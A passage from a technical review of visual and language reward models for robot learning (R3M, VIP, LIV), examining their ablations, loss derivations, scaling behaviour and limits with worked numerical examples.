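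Some later reward models keep the language score but don't use embedding distance. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) describes a network that takes a sequence of frames and a caption and predicts a score for each time step. Its training objective encourages the score to rise steadily through a successful run, and the score is used as the reward.

### What the ablation measured

Nair and colleagues evaluated R3M on 12 simulated tasks: five in FrankaKitchen, five in MetaWorld and two in Adroit, which simulates a dexterous hand. For each task they froze the encoder and trained a small policy network by behaviour cloning. The policy received the embedding and readings of the robot's position. It learned from 5, 10 or 25 demonstrations, or from 25, 50 or 100 in Adroit. They tested each policy every 1,000 training steps and reported its best success rate, which somewhat inflates the absolute figures.

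They then retrained the encoder with one component removed at a time.

| Version of R3M | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full version | 62.4% |
| Without random cropping | 60.4% |
| Without the L1 penalty | 59.4% |
| Without the language loss | 53.2% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.3 to 1.5 points, and only the language loss has an effect well above that. Removing it hurt performance most in Adroit. The L1 penalty helped in FrankaKitchen and MetaWorld, but the encoder did slightly better without it in Adroit. Nair and colleagues suspect that the larger number of demonstrations in Adroit had already reduced drift.

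The paper describes all three parts of the objective as important, but the ablation has no version without the time loss, so it doesn't show how much time contrast contributes, even to imitation. R3M outperformed MoCo, an image-only contrastive method trained on the same Ego4D frames, by about 10 points, but that comparison tests the whole objective at once.

The 9.2-point gain from language is also not evidence about distance. In the drawer example, a policy would benefit from the drawer entry even though the distance curve rises almost to the end. Nair and colleagues tested only behaviour cloning, warned that an embedding that is good for imitation might not be good for reinforcement learning, and left open whether the embeddings or the language head could supply a reward. When Ma and colleagues tried R3M's embeddings, the distance curves had more bumps than VIP's, and the distance was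 a poorer reward for planning.

### The head as a reward

In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) used the score from R3M's language head directly as a reward in RLBench, a simulator of tabletop tasks. The head took the first frame of the episode, the current frame and a written instruction as inputs. On recordings of expert episodes, its score followed progress better than those of two other vision-language methods, one of them based on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. But all three scores were very noisy and did not rise smoothly, so they thought a policy trained on such a signal was unlikely to reach a stable solution.

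They used R3M's score only to guide exploration before task training. The exploration reward weighted a novelty bonus at 0.9 and R3M's score, under a wide range of instructions, at 0.1. The robot then learned each task from a hand-written reward. Exploring this way first beat learning from scratch and matched or beat exploring with the novelty bonus alone.

One check, on a single cup-lifting task, makes it doubtful that the score was measuring the named task. The instructions were replaced with snippets of Shakespeare. Without the novelty bonus, exploration guided by Shakespeare prepared the robot about as well as exploration guided by relevant instructions. With the bonus, the Shakespeare version did much worse, so the wording did matter in that setting.

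Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics*, saw similar noise on real video. They ran R3M's released head frame by frame on videos of a human and a robot each opening a tap, with the phrase "opening the faucet". The scores jumped from one frame to the next and did not track the action in either video. CLIP did no better, while their own model, which learns to generate captions, picked out moments such as the hand touching the handle. The comparison is visual, uses a few examples and was designed to show off a competing model, but it agrees with the RLBench curves.

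The head had learned from human video to rank a few frames per clip, which were often far apart. Neither that training nor the loss requires small, even changes between neighbouring frames. A simulated robot arm also looks quite unlike a person's hands in a kitchen. The two tests cannot distinguish between these causes.

### Putting the score back into the distance

Removing the head is a simple way to make the language loss act on distance. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting the learning objectives of vision-language reward models* to compare several objectives on equal terms, noting that the head adds a considerable number of parameters. They replaced its score with the plain similarity between the embeddings of the current image and the sentence, and dropped the first frame and the size penalties. The language loss then trains the model to place later frames closer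 to the sentence than earlier ones, so the anchor is now the goal, as described by the sentence.

Roy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained vision-language network, SigLIP2, with each objective on 132 expert runs in MetaWorld, filmed from three viewpoints. They tested on three held-out tasks: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door. On 50 expert runs per task, they measured how well the order of the rewards matched the order of the frames, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The R3M-style objective averaged 61, compared with between 28 and 34 for VIP- and LIV-style objectives and −18 for the network before fine-tuning.

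Nearly all of that came from the language loss, which averaged 60 on its own. R3M's frame-to-frame time loss therefore added about one point. This fits the anchor argument, because the time loss in the comparison also anchors on the earliest frame. An even simpler triplet loss, which requires only that a later frame be closer to the sentence than an earlier one by some margin, averaged 63.

The result does not apply to the released R3M encoder. Roy and colleagues started from a different network and trained it on robot demonstrations from the same simulator as the test tasks, and they did not run a version with the head for comparison. They also used sentences as goals, so they did not test distances to a goal image.

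Even with language goals, the order was much less reliable away from expert behaviour. Roy and colleagues collected random and clumsy runs and tested how often each objective identified which of two moments had the higher true reward. The R3M-style objective was correct 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the expert runs, every objective failed at door opening, in which the robot has to reach the handle before it can move the door. The R3M-style score on that task was 14 with the three camera views combined.

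## VIP: distance trained as a value function

Unlike R3M's time loss, Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP) ties embedding distance to the number of steps left before the goal. It treats the negative distance between a frame and the goal image as the goal-conditioned value function, which is the negative discounted step count. The value is "implicit" because it comes from the embedding distance rather than a separate value network. VIP trains a ResNet-50 on the same Ego4D clips as R3M but needs no written descriptions.

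Ma and colleagues derived the loss from a reinforcement-learning problem that cannot be solved directly on the videos because they contain no recorded actions. Two steps in the derivation change what the final loss rewards.

### How the actions disappear

Suppose the people in the videos follow some policy, and the aim is to find the best policy for reaching the last frame of each clip. The only evidence is a fixed set of recordings, so a policy that strays far from them is hard to evaluate. Ma and colleagues therefore maximise reward minus a penalty for straying:

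E[ Σ γ^t r(o_t; g) ] − KL(d^π ‖ d^D)

Here d^π is how often the policy visits each image-action pair, and d^D is how often that pair appears in the dataset. The KL divergence between them is zero when they match and grows as the policy spends more time on pairs that are rare in the data. The dataset has no action labels, so the formula uses a placeholder for whatever the person did between one frame and the next.

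The next step comes from an earlier method, GoFAR, which Ma, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via f-Advantage Regression*, developed for robot data. Instead of searching over policies, it searches over the visit frequencies themselves. Not every set of frequencies is possible, because a policy can act in a state only as often as it arrives there. For every state s, the frequencies d must satisfy

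Σ_a d(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ × (flow into s from earlier states)

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to attach a price to violating it, called a Lagrange multiplier. Write V(s) for the price at state s. For any fixed prices, a formula gives the best frequencies, and substituting it leaves a problem in the prices alone. This is the dual problem:

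min over V of (1 − γ) E[ V(o_0; g) ] + log E[ exp( r + γV(o′; g) − V(o; g) ) ]

The first average is over starting frames, and the second is over pairs of consecutive frames, o and o′. The expression inside the exponential is the temporal-difference residual, which is the reward plus the discounted next value minus the current value. It is zero when the values are consistent, so the embedding distances act as a value function.

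The dual contains no actions. An action affects the problem only through the state it leads to, and if an action always has the same result in the same state, the recorded next frame already shows that result. Ma and colleagues had used this property of GoFAR to train a planner on one robot's data and then choose subgoals for a different robot with it. VIP extends the idea to images of people, which have no action labels.

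The reward is again −1 per step until the goal is reached. VIP takes its goals from the videos themselves. It picks a random stretch of a video, treats the first frame as the start and the last as the goal, and takes one pair of consecutive frames from within the stretch. This trains the encoder on a great many goals, though some will show an unfinished task, such as a hand halfway to a cup.

### From the dual to the trained loss

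The full problem also has an outer maximisation over the encoder: find the lowest expression over V, then the encoder that makes the result highest. Ma and colleagues assume that the best V has been found, and flip the sign so that training minimises a loss. They then set V(o; g) = −d(o), where d(o) is the straight-line distance between the embeddings of o and the goal. The result is

(1 − γ) d(o_0) − log E[ exp( d(o) − 1 − γd(o′) ) ]

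The last step uses Jensen's inequality, which gives −log E[e^x] ≤ log E[e^(−x)]. Ma and colleagues minimise the right-hand side because they found it numerically more stable. For consecutive frames o_k and o_{k+1}, this gives the trained loss:

L = (1 − γ) d(o_0) + log E[ exp( 1 + γd(o_{k+1}) − d(o_k) ) ]

The VIP paper's pseudocode uses these signs, and Ma and colleagues restate the loss with the same signs in the LIV paper. Equation 6, the final formula in the VIP paper, reverses the signs of the two distances inside the exponential. With those signs, correct distances on a three-step clip would have a loss of 2.06, but an encoder that gave every image the same embedding would have a loss of only 1.00. The reversal is evidently a misprint, and Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *TimeRewarder* that it contradicts both the pseudocode and the released code.

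Jensen's inequality has effects beyond stabilising the arithmetic. The losses below, calculated at γ = 0.98, compare the uneven curve that R3M's time loss accepted, with distances 100, 95, 90, 85 and 0, to an even curve that also starts at 100.

| Distances to the goal | Loss before Jensen's inequality | Trained loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 95, 90, 85, 0 | −80.6 | −4.1 |
| 100, 75.8, 51.0, 25.8, 0 | −22.8 | −22.8 |

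Before the inequality is applied, the exponential gives most weight to the step with the largest drop, so a curve with one large drop at the end has a lower loss than one that falls evenly. Afterwards, it gives most weight to the step with the least progress, and the even curve has a much lower loss. VIP's preference for even steps therefore depends on a substitution that Ma and colleagues made for numerical reasons.

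Setting V equal to minus the distance has the drawback of reversing the optimisation over V. The dual finds the optimal value by minimising over V, but once a single network supplies both V and the embedding, only the outer maximisation remains. Suppose two videos start from the same image A and end at the same goal. The person reaches the goal in one step in the first video, and in two steps, through B, in the second. The shortest-path distance to the goal is 1 from both A and B. With those distances, the trained loss is 0.46. Raising A's distance to 1.98, the length of the detour, lowers the loss to −0.19. Minimising the original dual would favour 1 over 1.98.

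When recordings show routes of different lengths between the same two frames, the trained loss favors the longer one, even though Ma and colleagues describe VIP in the LIV paper as learning the optimal value function. Two kitchen videos rarely share an exact frame, which limits this bias. But it can still arise, because similar images get similar embeddings and a single video often returns to nearly the same view.

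### The pull on each frame

The shortfall of a step is 1 + γd(o_{k+1}) − d(o_k). It is zero when the distances are consistent step counts, so that the current frame's distance to the goal equals one plus the discounted distance of the next frame. It is positive when the current frame is too close to the goal compared with the next one. Training reduces a positive shortfall by pushing the current frame away from the goal and pulling the next frame toward it. The other loss term, (1 − γ)d(o_0), pulls the first frame toward the goal with a weight of 0.02.

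Ma and colleagues call this implicit time contrast because their loss, before they apply Jensen's inequality, can be rearranged to resemble InfoNCE. The goal is the anchor, the first frame of the clip is its match, and the frames in between are the mismatches. This reverses ordinary time contrast, in which the match is the frame nearer in time. The loss does not directly push the mismatches away from the anchor. The frame before the goal has to be at distance 1, so the frame before that has to be at 1.98, and so on back through the clip. Distant frames end up far away because each frame's required distance builds on that of the next frame.

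VIP uses the goal as the anchor in its loss, so it trains the distances that a goal-image reward uses. R3M's printed loss does not train these distances. *VLD* (2025), which tries the VIP loss as one way to train a distance for robot navigation, describes the loss as pulling the start and goal together and repelling the intermediate frames.

That account describes the separate terms better than their sum. In a three-step clip with correct distances, each of the three pairs has a weight of one third. The first frame is also the current frame of the first pair, so it gets a push of 0.33 away from the goal and a pull of only 0.02 toward it. A middle frame gets a push of 0.33 from one pair and a pull of 0.327 from the pair before it, which nearly cancel. With evenly sampled pairs, the pull on the first frame exceeds the push only in clips of more than 50 steps. The first frame should still end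 up farther from the goal than any later frame, and the pull only discourages the encoder from placing it farther away than the number of steps requires.

### The loss on a three-step clip

The distances from the first section, 2.94, 1.98, 1 and 0, are the discounted step counts for a three-step clip at γ = 0.98. The table compares them with a curve with a bump and with the distances from an encoder that gives every frame the same embedding.

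| Distances to the goal | Shortfall of each step | Start term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.94, 1.98, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2.94, 1, 1.98, 0 | −0.96, 1.94, −0.98 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

The second curve has the same four distances as the first, but with the middle two swapped. Its first and last steps make more progress than they need to, but this barely offsets the bump. The three exponentials are 0.38, 6.96 and 0.38, so the bump gets about 90% of the weight in the next training update. By contrast, the single-view triplet loss was exactly zero for a curve with two bumps.

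The collapsed embedding is not a solution either, because it removes the start term but leaves every step short by 1. VIP can therefore avoid collapse on a single clip, without any mismatched images.

The penalty for standing still shrinks as the goal gets farther away, because discounting compresses large step counts. If two consecutive frames are both at distance 1, the shortfall is 0.98. If both are at distance 40, which corresponds to about 80 steps, it is 0.2. Ego4D clips run from 10 to 150 frames, so the loss is weakest on the early parts of the longest ones. A robot that starts equally far from its goal needs the distance to fall as it makes progress.

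### A loss without a fixed scale

Zero shortfall looks like the ideal, but it is not where the loss is lowest. Multiply the correct distances by a factor c. Each step's distance then exceeds the discounted next distance by c instead of 1, so every shortfall becomes 1 − c. The start term becomes (1 − γ) × c × (1 − γ³)/(1 − γ), which simplifies to c(1 − γ³). Together they give

L = (1 − c) + c(1 − γ³) = 1 − cγ³

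The loss falls without limit as c grows. For a clip of n steps, it equals 1 − cγ^n, so it falls more slowly for longer clips. The start term increases with c, but always by less than the rest of the loss decreases.

| Factor c | Loss, correct curve | Loss, curve with a bump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 2 | −0.88 | 1.91 |
| 10 | −8.41 | 9.89 |

Enlarging the embedding lowers VIP's loss only if the distance curve is well shaped. If the curve has a bump, enlarging the embedding raises the loss because the largest shortfall grows with the bump, whereas the same change brought R3M's printed time loss close to zero. For a fixed starting distance, VIP's loss is lowest when the steps are almost equal after discounting. On such a clip, the loss therefore determines the shape of the distance curve but not its size.

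Liu and colleagues, one of whom also co-authored VIP, call the objective unbounded and hard to optimise reliably. They are proposing a rival reward, but the algebra confirms that the objective is unbounded. They also report that the released code uses a reward of −1 for every sampled pair. This matches the calculation above, in which the current frame always comes before the goal, so the reward does not restore the scale.

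Two additions to VIP's training could matter here. For each clip, Ma and colleagues add three pairs of consecutive frames from other videos and measure their distances to this clip's goal. If both frames in a pair are at distance D, their shortfall is 1 − 0.02D, which reaches zero at D = 50. That is the discounted distance to a goal the robot never reaches, so these pairs train the encoder to treat other scenes as unreachable. The pairs do not stop the expansion, because the shortfall keeps falling as D grows past 50.

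The other addition is two weight penalties, each with a coefficient of 0.001. The VIP paper labels both L1 and does not explain what they act on. If they penalise the size of the embedding, as R3M's do, they also grow in proportion to c, so the outcome depends on whether they rise faster than the rest of the loss falls. On the three-step clip, the loss falls by 0.94 for each unit of c. An L1 penalty alone would outweigh that only if the absolute values of the 1,024 entries summed to more than about 940 at c = 1. On a clip of 100 steps, the loss falls by 0.13 per unit, so a sum of about 130 would be enough. Such penalties could plausibly stop the growth during training on long clips, but they do not set the distance to one unit per step.

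In one VIP experiment, Ma and colleagues trained two-dimensional embeddings on 100 simulated demonstrations of a sliding door, without penalties or mismatched videos. After 2,000 batches, the distance on a held-out demonstration fell smoothly toward the last frame. An unbounded loss can evidently give a usable curve if training stops after a limited number of updates.

The missing scale is harmless for many uses, because multiplying every distance by the same factor doesn't change which of two images is closer to the goal or where a distance curve has bumps. But without the scale, a distance of 20 can't be converted to a number of remaining steps. The scale also matters when a method adds the reward to another one or passes it through an exponential. On their real robot, Ma and colleagues weighted demonstrated actions by the exponential of the VIP reward, after multiplying the reward by 1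 for closing a drawer and by 0.1 for their other three tasks. The calculation also assumes the same factor everywhere, but a trained encoder could stretch distances more in one scene than in another.

### What the monotonicity proposition proves

Ma and colleagues support the idea of implicit repulsion with a proposition. Suppose that the dynamics are deterministic and that, for some encoder φ, the optimal value is exactly minus the embedding distance:

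V*(s; g) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖

Then for any two consecutive states s_t and s_{t+1} on an optimal path,

‖φ(s_t) − φ(g)‖ > ‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(g)‖

With k steps left, the optimal value is −(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). An optimal action reduces k by one, which raises the value and so reduces the distance. The distance would therefore fall at every step as a robot follows an optimal path.

This proof does not use the training loss, so the result holds for any encoder whose distances equal the true discounted step counts. The proof does not establish whether VIP's training comes close to such an encoder, and each of its assumptions can fail.

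Dynamics are deterministic only if the current state and action determine what happens next. A camera image often omits relevant information, such as the weight of a bottle or what the person intends to do. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches for a drawer, puts something in and withdraws. The same image occurs twice, with four steps left and then with one, so a model that sees single frames has to assign both the same distance. Regression on the number of steps would predict about 2.5, the average.

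VIP handles such a loop differently. Call the repeated image A and the two images between its occurrences B and C. To have no positive shortfall, A must be one discounted step farther than B, B one farther than C, and C one farther than A. Going round the loop once gives

d(A) ≥ 1 + γ + γ² + γ³d(A)

and this holds only when d(A) is at least 50, the distance of an unreachable goal. Smaller distances leave at least one step with a positive shortfall. Training has to compromise, so either the curve rises somewhere or an image one step from the goal gets a very large distance.

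The proposition also covers only optimal paths. Ma and colleagues argue that videos of people are goal-directed and so close to optimal, but they note that a 50-frame excerpt from Ego4D may not show a task from beginning to end. A person who pauses for ten frames on the way to a cup also adds ten steps to the count, though the cup is no harder to reach. VIP learns from the path the person took, and in the two-route example it favored the longer route.

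The assumption about Euclidean distance is easier to satisfy along one path than across a whole kitchen. For a single clip, the encoder can place the frames along a gently bending curve and match every discounted step count exactly. But if a gripper can move from a central position to any of three handles in one step, and between any two handles in two, the discounted distances should be 1 from the centre to each handle and 1.98 between handles. This is impossible in a Euclidean space of any dimension, because three points at distance 1 from a centre can't all be more than 1.73 apart. The distance is also symmetric, so it can't represent a task that is easier to do than to undo.

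Even if every assumption held, the proposition would cover only states on the optimal path. Suppose the distances to the goal along the successful path are 2.94, 1.98, 1 and 0, while the embedding of a gripper jammed beside the handle is at distance 0.5. The inequality still holds at every step of the path, but a planner comparing the jammed state with the state one step before success would choose the jammed state because its distance is smaller.

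VIP's training data don't close this gap. Every sampled clip reaches its goal because its last frame is the goal. If a person fumbles with a lid and gives up, the loss treats the fumbling as progress toward the frame in which they gave up. As in R3M, the mismatched videos rarely show a near miss in the same scene.

### A simpler value loss

If the benefit came merely from training distance as a value, a more direct loss might work as well. Ma and colleagues tested one, least-squares temporal difference, which minimises the average squared shortfall:

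L_LSTD = E[ ( 1 + γd(o_{k+1}) − d(o_k) )² ]

This version does fix the scale, because multiplying the correct distances by c gives a loss of (1 − c)², which is lowest at c = 1. The loss has no term for the distance from start to goal and no exponential that singles out the worst step. Ma and colleagues otherwise kept VIP's training set-up.

VIP and the least-squares encoder were each used to compute rewards for the MPPI planner in FrankaKitchen. In the easy setting, the gripper starts near the object and has 50 steps. In the hard setting, it starts above the edge of the stove for every task and has 100 steps. The least-squares encoder did better from easy starts than every earlier encoder in the comparison, including R3M, but fell well short of VIP from hard starts.

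The first result is good evidence for value training in general, because the least-squares loss shares little with VIP beyond requiring consistency between neighbouring frames. Better image features are unlikely to explain VIP's remaining advantage. When Ma and colleagues used the two encoders for behaviour cloning, average success was 53.6% with VIP and 51.5% with least squares, a smaller difference than when they used distance as the reward.

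Ma and colleagues attribute the gap on hard starts to the missing start-to-goal term, which they say captures long-range structure. The experiment can't establish this, because the two losses also differ in other ways. The least-squares loss averages over all pairs, whereas VIP's exponential concentrates on the worst ones. The least-squares loss also lacks the logarithm in which VIP places its mismatched videos, so it may omit those videos too.

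Discounting is another possible cause. At distance 40, two frames with no progress between them have a shortfall of 0.2. The squared error is 0.04, compared with 0.96 for the same stall at distance 1. VIP's exponential rises from 1 to 1.22 at distance 40, so its penalty is still noticeable. A least-squares encoder could therefore leave long flat stretches far from the goal while adding almost nothing to its loss. These stretches would hurt a planner with a 12-step horizon most when it starts far from the goal. Adding the start term to the least-squares loss, or removing it from VIP, would help to separate the explanations.

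Ma and colleagues also argue that VIP does better because least squares learns the value of what the people in the videos did and can't improve on it. The two-route example counts against this explanation. With B held at distance 1, least squares would put A at 1.49, halfway between the two recordings. The true shortest distance is 1, but VIP's trained loss is lower at 1.98 than at either 1 or 1.49.

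## LIV: one space for image and language goals

LIV (Language-Image Value learning) extends VIP so that a sentence can serve as the goal. Typing "open microwave" is easier than photographing the finished task. R3M also used sentences, but only through a separate head, not in its embedding distance. LIV jointly trains an image encoder φ, which embeds the camera image, and a text encoder ψ, which embeds a sentence l in the same space. A robot can therefore compare its camera image with a goal given as either an image or a sentence.

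Ma and colleagues trained LIV with a loss that combines VIP's value loss with the form of InfoNCE that CLIP uses to match images with captions. The value loss orders the frames of a video by their distance to the goal image. The combined loss also orders the frames by their distance to a sentence, but less directly.

### Two value losses, then one

Write S(o; g) for the similarity between image o and goal image g. VIP's trained loss is then

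L_image = −(1 − γ) S(o_0; g) + log E[ exp( 1 + S(o; g) − γS(o′; g) ) ]

where o_0 is the first frame of the clip, and o and o′ are consecutive frames. VIP sets S to minus the straight-line distance. LIV uses the scaled cosine, cos/(1 − γ).

The formula also works when the goal is a sentence. Replacing φ(g) with ψ(l) gives a language value loss, L_language, which trains the embedding so that a video's frames approach its caption. The first version of LIV adds the image and language losses. But each loss handles only one kind of goal, and neither compares a video's last frame with those of other videos to determine which one fits the caption. The picture of an open microwave and the words "open microwave" could therefore end up far apart.

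The objective that Ma and colleagues settled on keeps the image value loss and replaces the language value loss with InfoNCE:

L_LIV = L_image + L_match

L_match = −log [ e^cos(φ(g), ψ(l)) / E_g′ e^cos(φ(g′), ψ(l)) ]

Here g is the last frame of the captioned video, which is the match for the caption, and g′ runs over the last frames of all videos in the batch.

VIP uses any later frame of a video as the goal image, whereas LIV's clips always run to the end of the video and use the final frame, because the caption describes the outcome shown there. Each video therefore supplies only one goal image, and a frame from midway through a video, such as a hand on a half-open door, never serves as a goal.

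### A video that stands still

Ma and colleagues justify the replacement with a proposition about videos that consist of the goal frame shown twice. If every video in the dataset has this form, the language value loss equals InfoNCE plus 1.

The proof is short. The first frame is the goal frame, so the first term of the loss is −(1 − γ)S(g; l). In the second term, the current and next frames are identical, so S(o; l) − γS(o′; l) becomes (1 − γ)S(g′; l), where g′ is the repeated frame of any video in the dataset. The 1 inside the exponential multiplies the whole average by e, and the logarithm turns that factor back into an added 1. This leaves

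−(1 − γ)S(g; l) + log E_g′[ e^((1 − γ)S(g′; l)) ] + 1

Since −x + log y equals −log(e^x / y), the first two terms are InfoNCE. LIV defines S as a scaled cosine, so (1 − γ)S is the cosine, which gives L_match.

The result holds only if the average in the second term covers other videos' frames, each scored against this video's caption. If the average covered only the video's own frames, the two terms would cancel and the loss would be 1 for every encoder. If it pooled many videos but scored each against its own caption, the loss would be lowest when all matching pairs had the same similarity, even if that similarity was low. The alignment therefore comes entirely from the mismatched pairs. Ma and colleagues had added such pairs to VIP's loss by hand, whereas L_match has them built in.

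The proposition also suggests how to weight the two parts. Repeating the last frame of an ordinary captioned video adds a still pair, on which the language value loss is InfoNCE with a coefficient of 1. The first version of LIV weighted image and language goals equally, so Ma and colleagues also weight L_image and L_match equally.

This makes a one-to-one ratio natural but doesn't prove it is best. Weighting the two kinds of goal equally was already a choice, and the replacement discards whatever the model would have learned from moving frames through the language loss. Equal weights also don't give the two parts equal influence. At γ = 0.98, L_image multiplies every cosine by 50, while L_match as printed uses the bare cosine. CLIP's training multiplies its cosines by a learned factor, so the actual balance depends on whether LIV's training does the same. The paper's pseudocode also puts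 an extra 1 − γ in front of InfoNCE, which would cut its weight to 0.02. This is probably a mistake, since the text specifies a one-to-one ratio.

### A similarity with limits

VIP's distance has no upper limit, and its loss keeps falling as a well-shaped distance curve is scaled up. LIV's similarity is based on cosine, which doesn't depend on the length of the embeddings, so at γ = 0.98 it always lies between −50 and 50.

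This range covers all the possible values, which run from −50 to 0, but the match isn't exact. An image has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the goal scores 50 instead of 0. This turns out to be harmless. Adding a constant to every similarity lowers the first term of L_image and raises the second by the same amount. One can therefore measure distance down from the goal's own score:

D(o; g) = 50 − S(o; g) = 50 × (1 − cos(φ(o), φ(g)))

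The correct discounted distance for an image k steps from the goal is 50 × (1 − γ^k), so the correct cosine is γ^k. It is 1 at the goal, 0.98 one step away, 0.94 three steps away and 0.36 fifty steps away. A negative cosine would give a distance greater than 50, which is the correct distance when the goal can't be reached.

In LIV, D can't exceed 100, so the loss can't fall without limit as VIP's can, but it still favours stretching distances beyond one unit per step, especially on short clips. As with VIP, multiplying all the correct distances on a clip of n steps by c gives a loss of 1 − cγ^n. On a three-step clip, c can reach 34 before the first frame's distance hits 100, and the loss then falls to −31. On a hundred-step clip, c can't exceed 2.3.

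### From CLIP to kitchen videos

Ma and colleagues started from the weights of a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder and kept its architecture unchanged. LIV's training therefore mainly had to teach the model to represent progress toward a goal and to adapt CLIP's matching of images and text to household actions. They trained both encoders on EPIC-KITCHENS for 200,000 steps with a batch size of 512.

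The 90,000 segments average about 220 frames each, 20 million in total, and Ma and colleagues used the original frame rate. VIP's weakness far from the goal is therefore more severe on these segments. Over the first 50 frames of a 220-frame segment, the correct distance falls by only about 1 unit out of 50.

Ma and colleagues first tested the frozen encoders in behaviour cloning, with one policy for all the tasks in an environment. The policy received the embeddings of the current image and the instruction. LIV had the highest average success rate in all three environments. In FrankaKitchen it reached 29.3%, compared with 22.0% for CLIP, the next best. In MetaWorld it reached 30.6%, compared with 24.2% for VIP paired with a separate language model. On a real Franka arm that placed toy fruit in containers, they report 46% for LIV, about 30 percentage points above the next best encoder. That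 figure comes from one trained policy and ten attempts at each of nine tasks.

LIV's gains in simulation came from sentence embeddings that the policy could use together with the image embeddings. In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced each sentence embedding with a one-hot code, an arbitrary label that identifies the task but carries no meaning. LIV's success rate in FrankaKitchen dropped to 17.6%, close to VIP's 15.6%. In MetaWorld it dropped to 26.1%, slightly below CLIP and VIP, which both did better with the labels than with sentences. LIV's image embeddings alone were therefore not much more useful to a policy than those of the other encoders.

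### How a sentence gets its order

L_LIV has no term that compares an intermediate frame with the sentence. The image value loss orders the frames by their similarity to the last frame, and InfoNCE pulls the sentence toward the last frame. If the sentence and the last frame had the same embedding, every frame would be equally distant from both, so distance to the sentence would order the frames in the same way. But InfoNCE imposes a much weaker condition, that the sentence match its own video's last frame better than it matches other videos' last frames.

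The similarities between images and phrases can be very small. In an example published with LIV's code, Ma, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compare one kitchen frame with three phrases and get cosine similarities of 0.115 for "open microwave", −0.015 for "close microwave" and −0.100 for "wipe floor". The ranking is clear, but even the best phrase is almost at a right angle to the image.

A weak alignment like this can lose the order of the frames. Suppose the cosine between a sentence and the goal image is 0.115. The sentence's embedding then points mostly in a direction perpendicular to the goal image, and a frame's similarity to the sentence is

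0.115 × (cosine with the goal image) + 0.993 × (component in the perpendicular direction)

The table shows a three-step clip whose cosines with the goal image are exactly right. The frames also vary slightly in the perpendicular direction, which the image loss doesn't control. The last column compares the same frames with a sentence whose cosine with the goal image is 0.9.

| Steps left | Cosine with goal image | Perpendicular component | Cosine with sentence (alignment 0.115) | Cosine with sentence (alignment 0.9) |
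|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.941 | 0.02 | 0.128 | 0.856 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.01 | 0.120 | 0.868 |
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.03 | 0.143 | 0.895 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.115 | 0.900 |

With the weakly aligned sentence, the finished task scores lowest, and a robot that completed the last step would lose 1.4 units of reward. All the progress toward the goal image adds only 0.007 to the cosine with the sentence, so tiny variations in the other direction outweigh it. InfoNCE can't correct this because it uses only the 0.115 in the bottom row. With the strongly aligned sentence, the same variations don't cause this problem.

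The missing language value loss can't be the whole reason that pre-trained LIV's distance curves on robot videos were less smooth for sentences than for goal images. According to the paper's appendix, Ma and colleagues put that loss back in for pre-training, because it gave better models in early trials, and left it out for fine-tuning. The pre-trained encoder was therefore trained to order frames against sentences, at least on videos of people in kitchens. Fine-tuning on robot demonstrations without the loss gave nearly straight curves for both sentences and goal images on those same demonstrations. Pre-trained LIV also has to connect words with a robot arm and a simulated kitchen that look unlike anything in its videos, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that its rewards "do not always work" in unseen robot domains.

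*GenRL* (2024) found the same weakness when it tested the released encoder, without fine-tuning, on four simulated kitchen tasks with language goals. The best of four learning methods that used LIV averaged 0.20, against 0.76 for the paper's own system. Researchers who use LIV as a baseline now often fine-tune it first, as *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) does on expert trajectories.

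Fine-tuning LIV on some tasks doesn't guarantee good language rewards on others. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, fine-tuned LIV on 20 MetaWorld tasks with five demonstrations each and tested it on 17 new ones. Their own model, which predicts progress from a sequence of frames and an instruction, was better than the fine-tuned LIV at matching instructions to videos.

Roy and colleagues tested the language value loss more directly in their comparison of objectives. On the random and clumsy runs, the language value loss alone picked the better of two moments 58% of the time, compared with 66% for the R3M-style objective. Adding the image value loss lowered this to 56%, and adding InfoNCE as well, which makes the full LIV-style objective, lowered it to 52%, barely better than guessing. Their simple triplet loss scored 69%. They also found the LIV-style objective unstable unless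 they used a learning rate of 0.00001, the rate in the LIV paper. Ordering frames against the sentence seems to help, but a value loss may be a poor way to do it with so little data.

*Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents* (2025) contrasts LIV, which relies on the final frame, with DecisionNCE, which matches the instruction to the change between the first and last frames.

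### Fine-tuning for imitation

Ma and colleagues recommend the same objective for fine-tuning on robot data. To find out which parts of it matter, they fine-tuned CLIP with several objectives, froze it, and trained policies on the same data by behaviour cloning. The data were 250 demonstrations from FrankaKitchen, 50 for each of five tasks, and 50,000 short runs of random actions from MetaWorld, each captioned afterwards with the tasks it completed.

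| Objective used to fine-tune CLIP | FrankaKitchen | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 22.0% | 19.4% |
| InfoNCE alone | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Image value loss alone | 14.8% | 30.0% |
| Time contrast plus InfoNCE, best weight | 25.3% | 14.4% |
| LIV | 26.8% or 33.0% | 33.9% |

Fine-tuning CLIP with InfoNCE alone made it worse for imitation in both environments. InfoNCE trains only on the last frame of each demonstration, and Ma and colleagues argue that this distorts the embeddings of the earlier frames, which a policy also needs. Repeated captions may have added to the problem in FrankaKitchen. With five captions and a batch size of 64, each demonstration shares its caption with about a dozen others in the batch, and the loss as printed treats them all as mismatches. LIV's own InfoNCE term has the same flaw. The same InfoNCE-only fine-tuning made CLIP a better reward for planning.

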